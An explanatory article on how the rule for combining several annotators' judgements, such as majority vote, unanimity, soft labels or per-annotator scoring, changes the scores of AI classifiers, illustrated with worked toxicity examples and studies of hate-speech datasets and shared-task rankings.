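# How the rule for combining human judgements changes the results of AI evaluations

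## How several people's answers become one reference label

Many tasks used to evaluate AI models have indisputable answers, such as the value of a sum or whether a program passes its tests. For other tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot replies is better, evaluators ask human annotators (also called raters), who often disagree. Evaluators then need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's answers on one item into the reference label, the answer that counts as correct when they score the model. Most evaluators take a majority vote, but other rules are also in regular use, and the same model outputs can score well under one rule and poorly under another.

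The simplest reason to ask more than one person is that people make mistakes. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A single annotator gets 20% of items wrong, while the majority of five gets only about 6% wrong. This improvement depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. If an item misleads everyone in the same way, five votes are hardly better than one. Where expertise is rare, the majority can also outvote the only person who knows the answer.

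Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, give another reason to collect several answers. People may classify the same thing differently without any of them being wrong, and their answers are then a sample of what people think. A single label suits an evaluator who wants to cancel out mistakes, but may not suit one who wants a sample of opinion. A single label is usually more convenient, because accuracy (the share of items on which model and reference match) and most standard training methods need one right answer per item.

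### Rules that end in a single answer

Suppose five annotators mark each of four comments as toxic or not toxic. The comments get, in order, 5, 3, 2 and 1 "toxic" votes. Let $h_i$ be the share of annotators who call comment $i$ toxic, so the shares are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

Majority vote, union and unanimity are different cut-offs on that share. Under majority vote, a comment counts as toxic if $h_i > 1/2$. (With more than two labels, the reference is the label $k$ with the largest share, $\arg\max_k h_i(k)$.) Under the union rule, one "toxic" vote is enough, so $h_i > 0$. Under the unanimity or intersection rule, every annotator must vote "toxic", so $h_i = 1$. Majority vote therefore labels the first two comments toxic, union labels all four toxic, and unanimity labels only the first toxic.

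Three models can each score 4 out of 4 under a different rule. Model A labels the first two comments toxic and the last two not toxic, which matches the majority vote labels. Model B labels all four toxic, which matches the union labels. Model C labels only the first comment toxic, which matches the unanimity labels. If the evaluator switches from union to unanimity, Model B's score falls to 1 out of 4.

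Union and unanimity are also sensitive to the number of annotators. If each annotator has a 10% chance of calling a harmless comment toxic, the union rule will flag it 41% of the time with five annotators and 88% of the time with twenty. Adding annotators makes the majority label more stable, but it makes the union rule flag more comments and makes unanimous agreement rarer.

There is another kind of union, which applies to every label and not only to "toxic". *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, proposes a measure called Ghost Prediction: the share of items on which the model gives a label that no annotator gave. With $m_i$ for the model's answer and $Y_i$ for the set of labels that people gave, it is

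$$GP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[m_i \notin Y_i].$$

In the example, both answers have at least one supporter on three of the four comments. A, B and C all have a Ghost Prediction of zero, even though B and C give opposite answers on those three comments. The measure is good for catching answers that nobody would give, but much weaker at telling models apart when there are many annotators and they disagree.

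Consensus filtering drops contested items rather than assigning them a label. The evaluator keeps item $i$ only if $\max_k h_i(k) \geq \tau$, for some threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, only the first comment remains, and all three models get it right. With $\tau = 0.8$, the first and fourth remain; A and C get both right, and B gets one. Basile and colleagues list a stricter version that needs at least twelve raters and discards any item without a statistically significant majority. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that filtering wastes data and that training only on high-agreement items can give worse models. For evaluation, the worry is that the score covers only the easy items.

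Adjudication follows no formula. An expert may rule on the disputed items, or the annotators may settle them by discussion. In the usual procedure, as *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes it, annotators discuss their reasons until they agree on one label, and any earlier label that differed from it counts as an error. Counting it as an error is fair if the discussion revealed a misreading, but less fair if the annotator gave way to a more confident colleague.

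### Rules that keep the spread of answers

A soft label records the share of people who gave each answer, while a hard label is a single answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). If 62% of people say entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction, majority vote keeps only the label "entailment".

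The loss can be worse on rating scales. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared task, a competition in which many teams build systems for the same data. In one item, four annotators rated how similar two questions were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. One question was about seeing an alien craft and the other about seeing an alien. The ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. No rating had a majority, and the average, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating. The soft label gives each rating a share of 0.25.

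To score a model against soft labels, an evaluator needs the model's probabilities and a measure of how far they are from the human shares. One such measure is the mean squared error, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - h_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability of "toxic" and $h_i$ is the human share. Suppose Model D gives the four comments probabilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.2. If the evaluator turns these into yes-or-no answers at 0.5, D is narrowly wrong on the second and third comments and scores 2 out of 4 under majority vote. But its mean squared error is only 0.014, because its probabilities are close to the human shares even on those two contested comments. Model A's error is 0.09, with its yes-or-no answers counted as probabilities of 1 and 0. Kohli sums the error over all labels, which would double both figures here without changing the models' order.

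Total variation distance is another common choice. For two distributions $p$ and $h$ over the same labels it is

$$TV(p,h) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p(k) - h(k)|,$$

which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they share no label at all. With two labels it reduces to $|p_i - h_i|$. It ignores the order of labels, so for rating scales Leonardelli and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, under which a near miss costs less than a far one.

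Individual-level scoring avoids a combined reference altogether. The evaluator compares the model with each of the $J$ annotators separately and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[m_i = y_{ij}],$$

where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer on item $i$. Model A matches five annotators out of five on the first comment, then three, three and four, for a score of 0.75. That looks mediocre next to its 4 out of 4 under majority vote. But A already sides with the larger group on every comment, so no model that gives one answer per comment can do better. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a variant without this ceiling, in which the system knows whose answer it has to predict and can give a different one for each person.

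| How the evaluator scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Union ("toxic" if anyone says so) | 2/4 | 4/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Unanimity ("toxic" if everyone says so) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Comments with at least 4 of 5 in agreement | 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Individual-level scoring | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Squared error against soft labels (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
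| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The same kind of reversal occurs with real models. Kohli trained one copy of a language model on majority labels and another on the full distribution of 100 annotators' answers. Their accuracy against the majority was nearly the same, at 0.769 and 0.778. The majority-trained copy did much better on calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right (0.036 against 0.098), but worse on squared error against the human shares (0.118 against 0.079). The majority reference explains the calibration result. If 62% of people choose entailment and a model gives it a probability of 62%, a test that treats the majority label as true will count the model as underconfident.

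Soft labels need more annotators than the three to five per item that most benchmarks collect. With five annotators and two labels, each label's share can only be a multiple of 0.2. In Kohli's experiments, about ten annotators per item gave most of the gain in matching the distribution of human answers, but the model needed twenty to fifty to learn which items divide people.

A distance also means little without a human baseline. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) used total variation distance to compare models with people on inference from text and from pictures, and every model was further from the human distribution on pictures than on text. That relative comparison is informative, but a single distance is harder to interpret. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the distance between a group of models and the human annotators was 0.49, only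 slightly more than the 0.45 between groups of the human annotators. With broader categories, the distances were 0.32 and 0.19, so the models looked much less like another group of human annotators.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

Every rule so far gives each annotator an equal say. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to drop that assumption even when nobody knows the right answers. Their case was patient records. In outline, each item has one true label, each label has a prevalence $\pi_k$ (how common it is), and each annotator $j$ has a table of error rates, in which $\theta_j(k,l)$ is the chance that $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that item $i$ truly belongs to category $k$:

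$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij}).$$

The error rates are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them together with the true labels. It begins with a rough guess at the labels, typically from the vote shares, and works out how often each annotator departs from that guess. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method needs to know who cast which vote, so the counts 5, 3, 2 and 1 alone would not be enough.

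The resulting label can differ from the majority's. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example with two categories, where category 2 covers 80% of all items. Two annotators label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. When the true category is 2, the first two wrongly answer 1 in 40% and 30% of cases. When it is 1, the third wrongly answers 2 in only 10% of cases. The calculation gives the majority's label a probability of 0.11. Answers clicked at random cancel out of the calculation, and an annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, as long as there are not too many such annotators.

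How much this helps depends on the annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item and found that the Dawid–Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotators were deliberately bad. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models of this general kind and also reports that the approach has outdone majority voting at finding reference labels.

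But a simulation of this sort gives every item a true label from the outset. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers, point out that the whole family of methods makes the same assumption and treats disagreement as noise around a single hidden answer. An annotator who consistently sees an insult where most colleagues see a joke will therefore be assigned a high error rate. That rate may be correct, but there is no way to check this with the method, because it cannot represent the possibility that both readings are fair.

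### Measuring agreement

Evaluators usually report how much their annotators agreed. Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. Five annotators make ten pairs per comment. On the four comments, 10, 4, 4 and 6 pairs agree, so raw agreement is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

Raw agreement is hard to compare across tasks, because some of it is luck. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the case of a dataset in which 95% of utterances belong to one category. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. The usual correction is

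$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

where $A_o$ is observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance.

Cohen's kappa applies this to two annotators and calculates $A_e$ from how often each one uses each label. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. One of them uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so chance agreement is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and kappa is 0.35.

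Krippendorff's alpha is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from everyone's pooled answers. It works with any number of annotators, with missing answers, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. For the four comments, $D_o$ is 0.40. Eleven of the twenty votes are "toxic", so $D_e = 2 \times 11 \times 9 / (20 \times 19) = 0.52$ and alpha is 0.23. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with the same 60% raw agreement but an alpha of only 0.095. In that example, 14 of the 20 answers fall in one category, so more of the agreement could be due to chance.

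Computational linguists have often treated 0.67 as the minimum acceptable value, and 0.23 is far below it. Neither coefficient measures correctness, however. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. Low agreement also doesn't show that a question is a matter of taste. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 among readers grading ovarian cancer slides.

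### Why annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree only because one of them slips, by misreading a sentence, clicking the wrong option or losing focus when tired. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If five annotators share exactly the same view but each slips one time in five, about a quarter of their items will still end in a 3–2 split. Two of the four comments above have that split, and we cannot tell from the counts alone whether anybody really disagreed about them.

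Unclear instructions and unclear items cause another kind of disagreement. If the guidelines don't specify whether quoting a slur counts as toxic, each annotator will make up a policy, and adding one sentence might remove the disagreement. Guidelines also differ in whether annotators should give their own view (descriptive annotation) or apply a fixed standard (prescriptive annotation). Short texts often lack the context needed to settle their meaning, and rewording the guidelines can't supply it.

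Annotators also disagree because they hold different views. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with their judgements of toxicity, including how they treat African American English. On word similarity and language inference, however, demographic traits do not consistently explain who gives which answer, so persistent splits do not necessarily reflect differences between social groups.

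### Removing noise or keeping perspectives

Plank divides the methods for handling variation in people's answers into those that resolve it, by aggregating the answers or filtering the items, and those that keep it. She uses the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation, as distinct from errors such as attention slips. She prefers it to "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all hold.

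The older tradition assumes that each item has a right answer and that annotators who give a different one are usually mistaken. This assumption fits questions like "Does this image contain a bird?", one of Plank's examples, but is doubtful for "Is this comment toxic?". The approach also works only if the annotators' errors mostly cancel out, or if a reliability model is good enough to correct for those that don't.

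Perspectivism is the view that some disagreement is information worth keeping. Among its forerunners were Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who in 2015 criticised the idea that crowdsourced annotation has a single truth behind it. Basile and colleagues set out a programme for perspectivism under the name "data perspectivism", and Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a version under the same title in 2023 that distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect many judgements but may still reduce them to one label, for example by a weighted vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training or evaluation. Both forms cost more because they need several raters per item, and keeping all the labels complicates evaluation because there is no longer a single answer key.

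Perspectivism also relies on demanding assumptions. Annotators must have considered their answers, or the evaluator will preserve typing errors as points of view. The annotator pool must also resemble the people whose opinions matter, because the distribution of five crowdworkers' answers, however faithfully recorded, describes only those five people. Basile and colleagues accept that some divergent labels come from inattention or negligence, and list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats combining conflicting labels as a collective decision that can be analysed with voting theory. On that view, the people affected by a system may have a claim to help choose the labels, even if they never annotated anything.

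Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested how much of the variation is error. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items, drawn from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, the same four people read all the reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. The first round produced 878 distinct labels across the 500 items. Of these, 749 remained when at least one of the annotators who gave a label had to accept their own reason for it, and 642 remained when a majority of the other annotators had to accept the reason. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 under the self-check and to 0.69 under the peer check, so only the peer check raised it above the 0.67 line.

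The two checks sometimes conflicted. One item paired a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents with the claim that they can cost as much as five dollars. The annotator who had called this a contradiction later rejected that reasoning, while two colleagues accepted it. Some retractions may have been changes of mind rather than admissions of error, since the annotators were reading each other's arguments. Still, annotators rejected 15% of their own labels on a second look, which makes it hard to justify treating every answer as a perspective. Even after the peer check, items kept an average of 1.28 labels each, so a single reference label would have discarded answers that the annotators' colleagues thought reasonable.

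## Toxicity classifiers scored against the majority and against individuals

A toxicity classifier gives one verdict on each comment, and that verdict applies to everyone on the platform, including people who disagree with it. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* how well such classifiers perform when they are scored against each person's judgement separately.

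The main dataset comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and contains 1.8 million online comments, each rated by four to ten people. The usual score is ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best published model scored 0.95 against the combined labels, which makes the problem look nearly solved.

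### Separating slips from opinions

The simplest way to score a classifier against individuals is to count every vote as an opinion, but some votes are slips. Gordon and colleagues wanted to use each annotator's "primary label" instead, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. They estimate how these labels are distributed in four steps.

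The first step is to find out how often people slip. Jigsaw's data includes 100,696 ratings in which someone judged a comment they had already judged. Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability $p$. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is $r = 2p(1-p)$, which gives

$$p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

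Few comments have enough repeat ratings for a separate estimate of the slip rate, so the method pools comments with similar vote splits. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of about 17.6%.

The second step removes the slips from the vote shares. If the true share of "toxic" opinions is $h^*$, the observed share is $h = (1-p)h^* + p(1-h^*)$. Solving for the true share gives

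$$h^* = \frac{h-p}{1-2p}.$$

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, this is $(0.6-0.176)/(1-0.352) \approx 0.65$, so a 60/40 split becomes roughly 65/35. When the minority's share is smaller than the slip rate, the method sets it to zero and treats the comment as unanimous. When the slip rate is zero, the vote shares stay the same. The procedure therefore falls between individual-level scoring and majority vote, and it gets closer to majority vote as the slip rate rises.

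The third step draws a new set of answers for each comment from the corrected shares (ten per comment for Jigsaw). The last step computes any ordinary metric on the new set, comparing the classifier's one answer for each comment with all the answers drawn for it. The method corrects the proportions of votes without identifying which votes were slips.

Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that at least one annotator had rated three or more times, taking that person's most common answer as the primary label. They then kept one rating per person and applied the correction. Compared with raw votes, the correction moved accuracy 27.4% closer to its value on the primary labels and ROC AUC 35.5% closer, leaving most of the gap in place.

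### Why a perfect majority predictor still falls short

Take a comment that 60% of people call toxic and 40% call harmless. If a classifier says "toxic" with probability $q$, the share of people it can expect to agree with is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

The best choice is $q=1$, and the score is then 0.6. Better training cannot raise it, because 40% of people will reject the verdict whatever the classifier has learned. Imitating the crowd is worse: a classifier that says "toxic" 60% of the time agrees with only 52% of people on average. Over a whole dataset, the ceiling on accuracy is the average size of the largest group,

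$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_k h_i(k).$$

Removing slips raises the ceiling for our comment to about 0.65. The same ceiling applies to a human moderator or a language model that must give a single verdict on the comment's toxicity.

To find the highest possible score on real data, Gordon and colleagues built an "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer. It gets 1.0 on everything under the standard scoring, but its ROC AUC is 0.734 against the corrected individual labels in the Jigsaw data. The paper's headline fall from 0.95 to 0.73 compares a real model under the standard scoring with the oracle scored against individual labels. A popular model from Jigsaw's public competition, scored both ways, shows a similar fall, from 0.973 to 0.726.

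The oracle's recall is 0.494, so about half of all individual "toxic" judgements are about comments the majority considers harmless. Its precision is 0.774, so when the majority calls a comment toxic, about 23% of people disagree. The standard score leaves out most people who object to a comment that only a minority finds toxic.

The oracle outputs only yes or no, but a classifier can also raise its ROC AUC by ranking comments by how many people object to them. The four comments in the earlier example received 5, 3, 2 and 1 "toxic" votes out of five. Scored against all twenty votes, the majority's yes-or-no answers get a ROC AUC of 0.75, while a model that outputs the vote shares gets 0.83. So 0.734 is a ceiling for classifiers that output only yes or no, and a classifier with graded outputs could exceed it.

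The oracle's results on all five tasks were as follows.

| Task | Metric | Every vote counted | Slips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment toxicity | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Which meaning a word has in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

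Majority labels are nearly harmless for word meanings and fairly harmless for photographs, but they hide much more on the other three tasks. The credibility figure is the least reliable because it rests on 26 crowdworkers' ratings of 50 articles, with no repeat ratings. For such datasets, Gordon and colleagues estimate slips with singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems. It predicts each person's answers from those of similar people and treats what it can't predict as slips, so someone with a firm but unusual opinion will look careless. The choice of estimator matters quite a lot. On the Jigsaw data, where they could also estimate slips from repeat ratings, this method gave a ROC AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734.

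### Classifiers that predict each annotator

Gordon and colleagues changed only the scoring, whereas *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) changed the classifiers. It used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by a pool of 18 annotators, with about three annotators per post.

The baseline learned to predict the majority label. The "ensemble" used a separate model for each annotator. The "multi-label" model gave 18 answers from one shared output layer, and the "multi-task" model had a shared body with a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. Every model except the baseline could be scored in two ways, by comparing the majority of its predicted answers with the actual majority or by comparing each predicted answer with that annotator's actual answer. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged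 posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged.

| Model | F1 against the majority | F1 against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.3 | not reported |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The multi-task model scored highest against both the majority and individuals. The ensemble scored 3.4 points below the multi-label model against the majority but matched it against individuals. The score against individuals is missing for a model that predicts only the majority label, so we can't tell whether a model that predicts each annotator's label would agree with individuals more often.

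The advantage was also less clear on a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, where the multi-task model beat the baseline on two of six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped annotators with too few labels to learn from, it beat the baseline on four, though the ranges largely overlapped.

Predicting when people would disagree was a more consistent benefit. On the Gab posts, the spread of the model's 18 answers tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence. The spread averaged 0.049 when the model got the majority label right and 0.170 when it got it wrong, out of a maximum of 0.25. A platform could use the spread to send contested posts to human moderators. It may not need a separate head for each annotator, since a single model trained directly to predict disagreement did about equally well.

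Newer work has mostly moved to soft labels. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared training on soft labels with majority training and ensembles, using two base models on each of four datasets (hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony, and stance on controversial topics). It measured how far each model's predictions were from the distribution of human labels using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The soft-label model had the lowest divergence in all eight comparisons, but the highest accuracy against the majority label in only three. For irony, the choice of reference reversed the ranking of one soft-label model and its majority-trained counterpart. The soft-label model had lower accuracy (74.4% versus 79.1%), but its divergence was also much lower (0.134 versus 0.655).

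Muscato and colleagues also report that soft labels did better in seven of eight comparisons on macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each class. Some of the competing models were easy to beat. On hate speech, they had about 91.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 near 48, which is what a classifier gets if it never flags anything.

Prompting has had mixed results too. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted four small open language models to consider several perspectives before labelling a post. This helped the models predict the majority label, but they struggled to reproduce the individual labels or the spread of labels. Much stronger models now exist, so these results may be a poor guide to what prompting can do today.

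### The boundary between hateful and offensive

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers also named the community under attack and highlighted the words behind their decision.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, describe those crowdworkers' disagreement as concentrating at the hate/offensive boundary. Of the 950 test posts without a unanimous label, 405 (42.6%) had votes for hate and offensive but none for normal. That is more than the third we'd expect if splits fell evenly on the three possible pairs of labels, but most contested posts still had at least one vote for normal.

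Their significance test instead compares how often annotators disagreed on posts with different majority labels. Annotators were not unanimous on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal posts. This is partly to be expected, because "offensive" sits between "normal" and "hateful", so annotators can depart from it in both directions.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. The first was trained on majority labels and the second on soft labels. The third had a head for each of 106 annotators and averaged the heads' outputs.

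| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, hate/offensive splits | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Confidence when wrong on those splits | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Accuracy was at least 22 points lower on contested posts than on unanimous ones, whichever labels the model had learned from. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can recover what majority voting has discarded, and that the problem has to be fixed before training, for example by replacing the three categories with a graded scale of harm.

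That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because all the accuracy figures still use the majority label as the reference. On a contested post this label is the outcome of a 2–1 vote. Suppose a share $s$ of the population would say "hate" and the rest "offensive". Three random annotators split 2–1 for hate with probability $3s^2(1-s)$ and 2–1 for offensive with probability $3s(1-s)^2$. Given that they split, the chance that hate won is

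$$\frac{s^2(1-s)}{s^2(1-s)+s(1-s)^2} = s.$$

If opinion is split 60/40, a model that always predicts the larger group's label will match the reference on only 60% of the contested posts. The soft-label model matched it on 60.5% of the hate/offensive splits. Three votes per post are too few to show whether that is close to the best possible result or whether the model poorly represents a population that splits 80/20, where the ceiling would be 80%.

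The failure is therefore weak evidence against soft labels in general. Soft labels train a model to predict how divided people are, but the study tested whether the model could predict the majority label when the vote was close. It does not report how far the model's probabilities were from the shares of annotators who chose each label, the measure on which soft labels did well in the experiments by Muscato and colleagues. The labels were also coarse because each post had only three annotators, well below the ten or so that gave most of the benefit in Kohli's experiments.

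Soft labels lowered the model's confidence on its mistakes, which is useful if someone acts on the confidence, but that doesn't help a platform that has to either remove the post or leave it up. The per-annotator model has a more serious problem, because its accuracy on contested posts whose majority label was "offensive" was 0.245, compared with 0.454 for the majority-trained model. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging the heads at the end can remove minority views that individual heads have learned.

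### Do systems change places when the scoring changes?

The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks offer a broader test, because dozens of teams have entered them with very different systems. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, ranked thirty teams on four datasets of hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive language. The main metric was cross-entropy against the soft labels,

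$$-\sum_k h(k)\log p(k),$$

which penalises a system heavily for being confident where people are not. They also published a ranking by F1 against the majority.

The 2025 edition moved to irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, and dropped the majority-based score. It ranked systems in two ways. The first ranking used the distance between the predicted and human distributions of answers, with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The second used errors in predicting each annotator's answer, with the error rate for categories and the average distance from the annotator's rating for scales. The table shows the overall places of the leading systems and one baseline.

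| System | Edition | Soft labels | Majority labels | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duxy | 2023 | 1 | 2= | – |
| chencheng498 | 2023 | 2 | 1 | – |
| king001 | 2023 | 3 | 7 | – |
| PALI | 2023 | 4 | 2= | – |
| Opt-ICL | 2025 | 1 | – | 1 |
| DeMeVa | 2025 | 2 | – | 2 |
| twinhter | 2025 | 3 | – | 3 |
| McMaster | 2025 | 4 | – | 4 |
| BoN Appetit | 2025 | 5 | – | 6= |
| Always the commonest answer | 2025 | 8 | – | 5 |

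In 2023 the same seven teams filled the first seven places under both rules, though in a different order and with a different winner. Rankings changed more on individual datasets. On a set of Arabic tweets about women, two teams, Lon-eå and Sana, came joint first by F1 and joint 14th by cross-entropy, with the same predictions. The first nine places by F1 were within one point of each other, so coming first meant little. But the cross-entropy gap was large (0.666 against 0.469 for the leaders), and neither team's predictions would have given a user a good picture of how divided people were.

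The overall 2023 rankings may also understate how much a single system's rank changes with the metric. Teams could submit up to five sets of predictions per dataset, and each ranking used the set that scored best on its own metric. A team could therefore place well in both rankings by submitting two systems, each tuned for one metric.

The scoring rule matters most on items that divide annotators. Among the fourteen best systems of 2023, Leonardelli and colleagues found a moderate correlation between F1 and cross-entropy where annotators mostly agreed, but only a weak one where they didn't. On items with splits between 40/60 and 60/40, the systems' yes-or-no answers didn't match the majority label 46% of the time, only slightly better than random guessing. However, some of those items were exact ties, for which the organisers had picked the "majority" label at random.

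In 2025 the top four places were the same whether systems were scored against soft labels or individual annotators' answers. This is partly because, as Leonardelli and colleagues note, the top three systems predicted each annotator's answer first and derived the distribution from those predictions. Lower in the table, rankings differed more between the two rules. On the irony dataset, a baseline that always gave the most common answer ranked eighth by distribution and joint second by individual error. Its individual error rate was 31.6%, and only the winner, at 28.9%, was significantly better. Several systems therefore beat the baseline at predicting how annotators would divide on irony, but were not significantly better at predicting each annotator's answer.

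No edition ranked the same systems under all three rules with full results, so the evidence for a three-way comparison is incomplete. The 2025 test annotators had also all appeared in the training data, which won't be true of most of a platform's users.

### Dissent or carelessness?

The obvious objection to scoring against individuals is that it counts annotators' mistakes as classifier errors. If annotators contradict themselves 25% of the time, the figure that Xu and Jurgens cite, the formula above for yes-or-no questions implies that about 15% of answers are slips. A classifier could lose that many points even if no annotator really disagreed with it.

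*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports on a classifier whose predictions differed from the reference labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts from the HateXplain dataset. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts that insulted people for their identity. They did not review posts where the classifier matched the label, so we don't know how many of those labels they would also have rejected. The reference labels were majority votes. If the reviewers are right, voting did not remove the careless labels, so the objection about carelessness applies to majority labels as well as individual ones.

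Gordon and colleagues respond by estimating the slips and removing them. On Jigsaw this raises the oracle's ROC AUC from 0.697 to 0.734, still far from 1.0, so carelessness on the scale they measured explains only a small part of the drop. It explains more on the credibility task, but the slip rate there is uncertain. Their method also makes the debatable assumption that everyone has a primary label, even someone who would accept either verdict on a borderline comment. A classifier that gives the other answer then loses credit for a decision that person wouldn't mind.

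Another reply is to ask why annotators disagreed. For the 2023 shared task's offensive-language tweets, later annotators assigned a presumed reason to each disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues report that these annotators attributed less than 1% of disagreements to sloppiness, around 15% to missing information, 20% to ambiguous text and over 65% to subjective judgement. These numbers seem too favourable to generalise, because the dataset's creators had selected tweets likely to divide people, and later annotators could not easily tell from a tweet whether somebody had clicked the wrong button.

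Muhumuza and colleagues instead compared the words that annotators had highlighted. When one annotator labelled a text hateful and another labelled it offensive, their highlights usually overlapped substantially, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This makes it less likely that they disagreed because one of them misread the text. But an annotator might still draw the line between hateful and offensive differently from one day to the next, which only repeat ratings could reveal.

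The most convincing evidence of real dissent comes from another dataset in the 2023 task, which contains tweets about Brexit and immigration. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people in a control group labelled every tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. Random errors would be expected to go both ways, although six people are too few to show how the wider groups would label the tweets.

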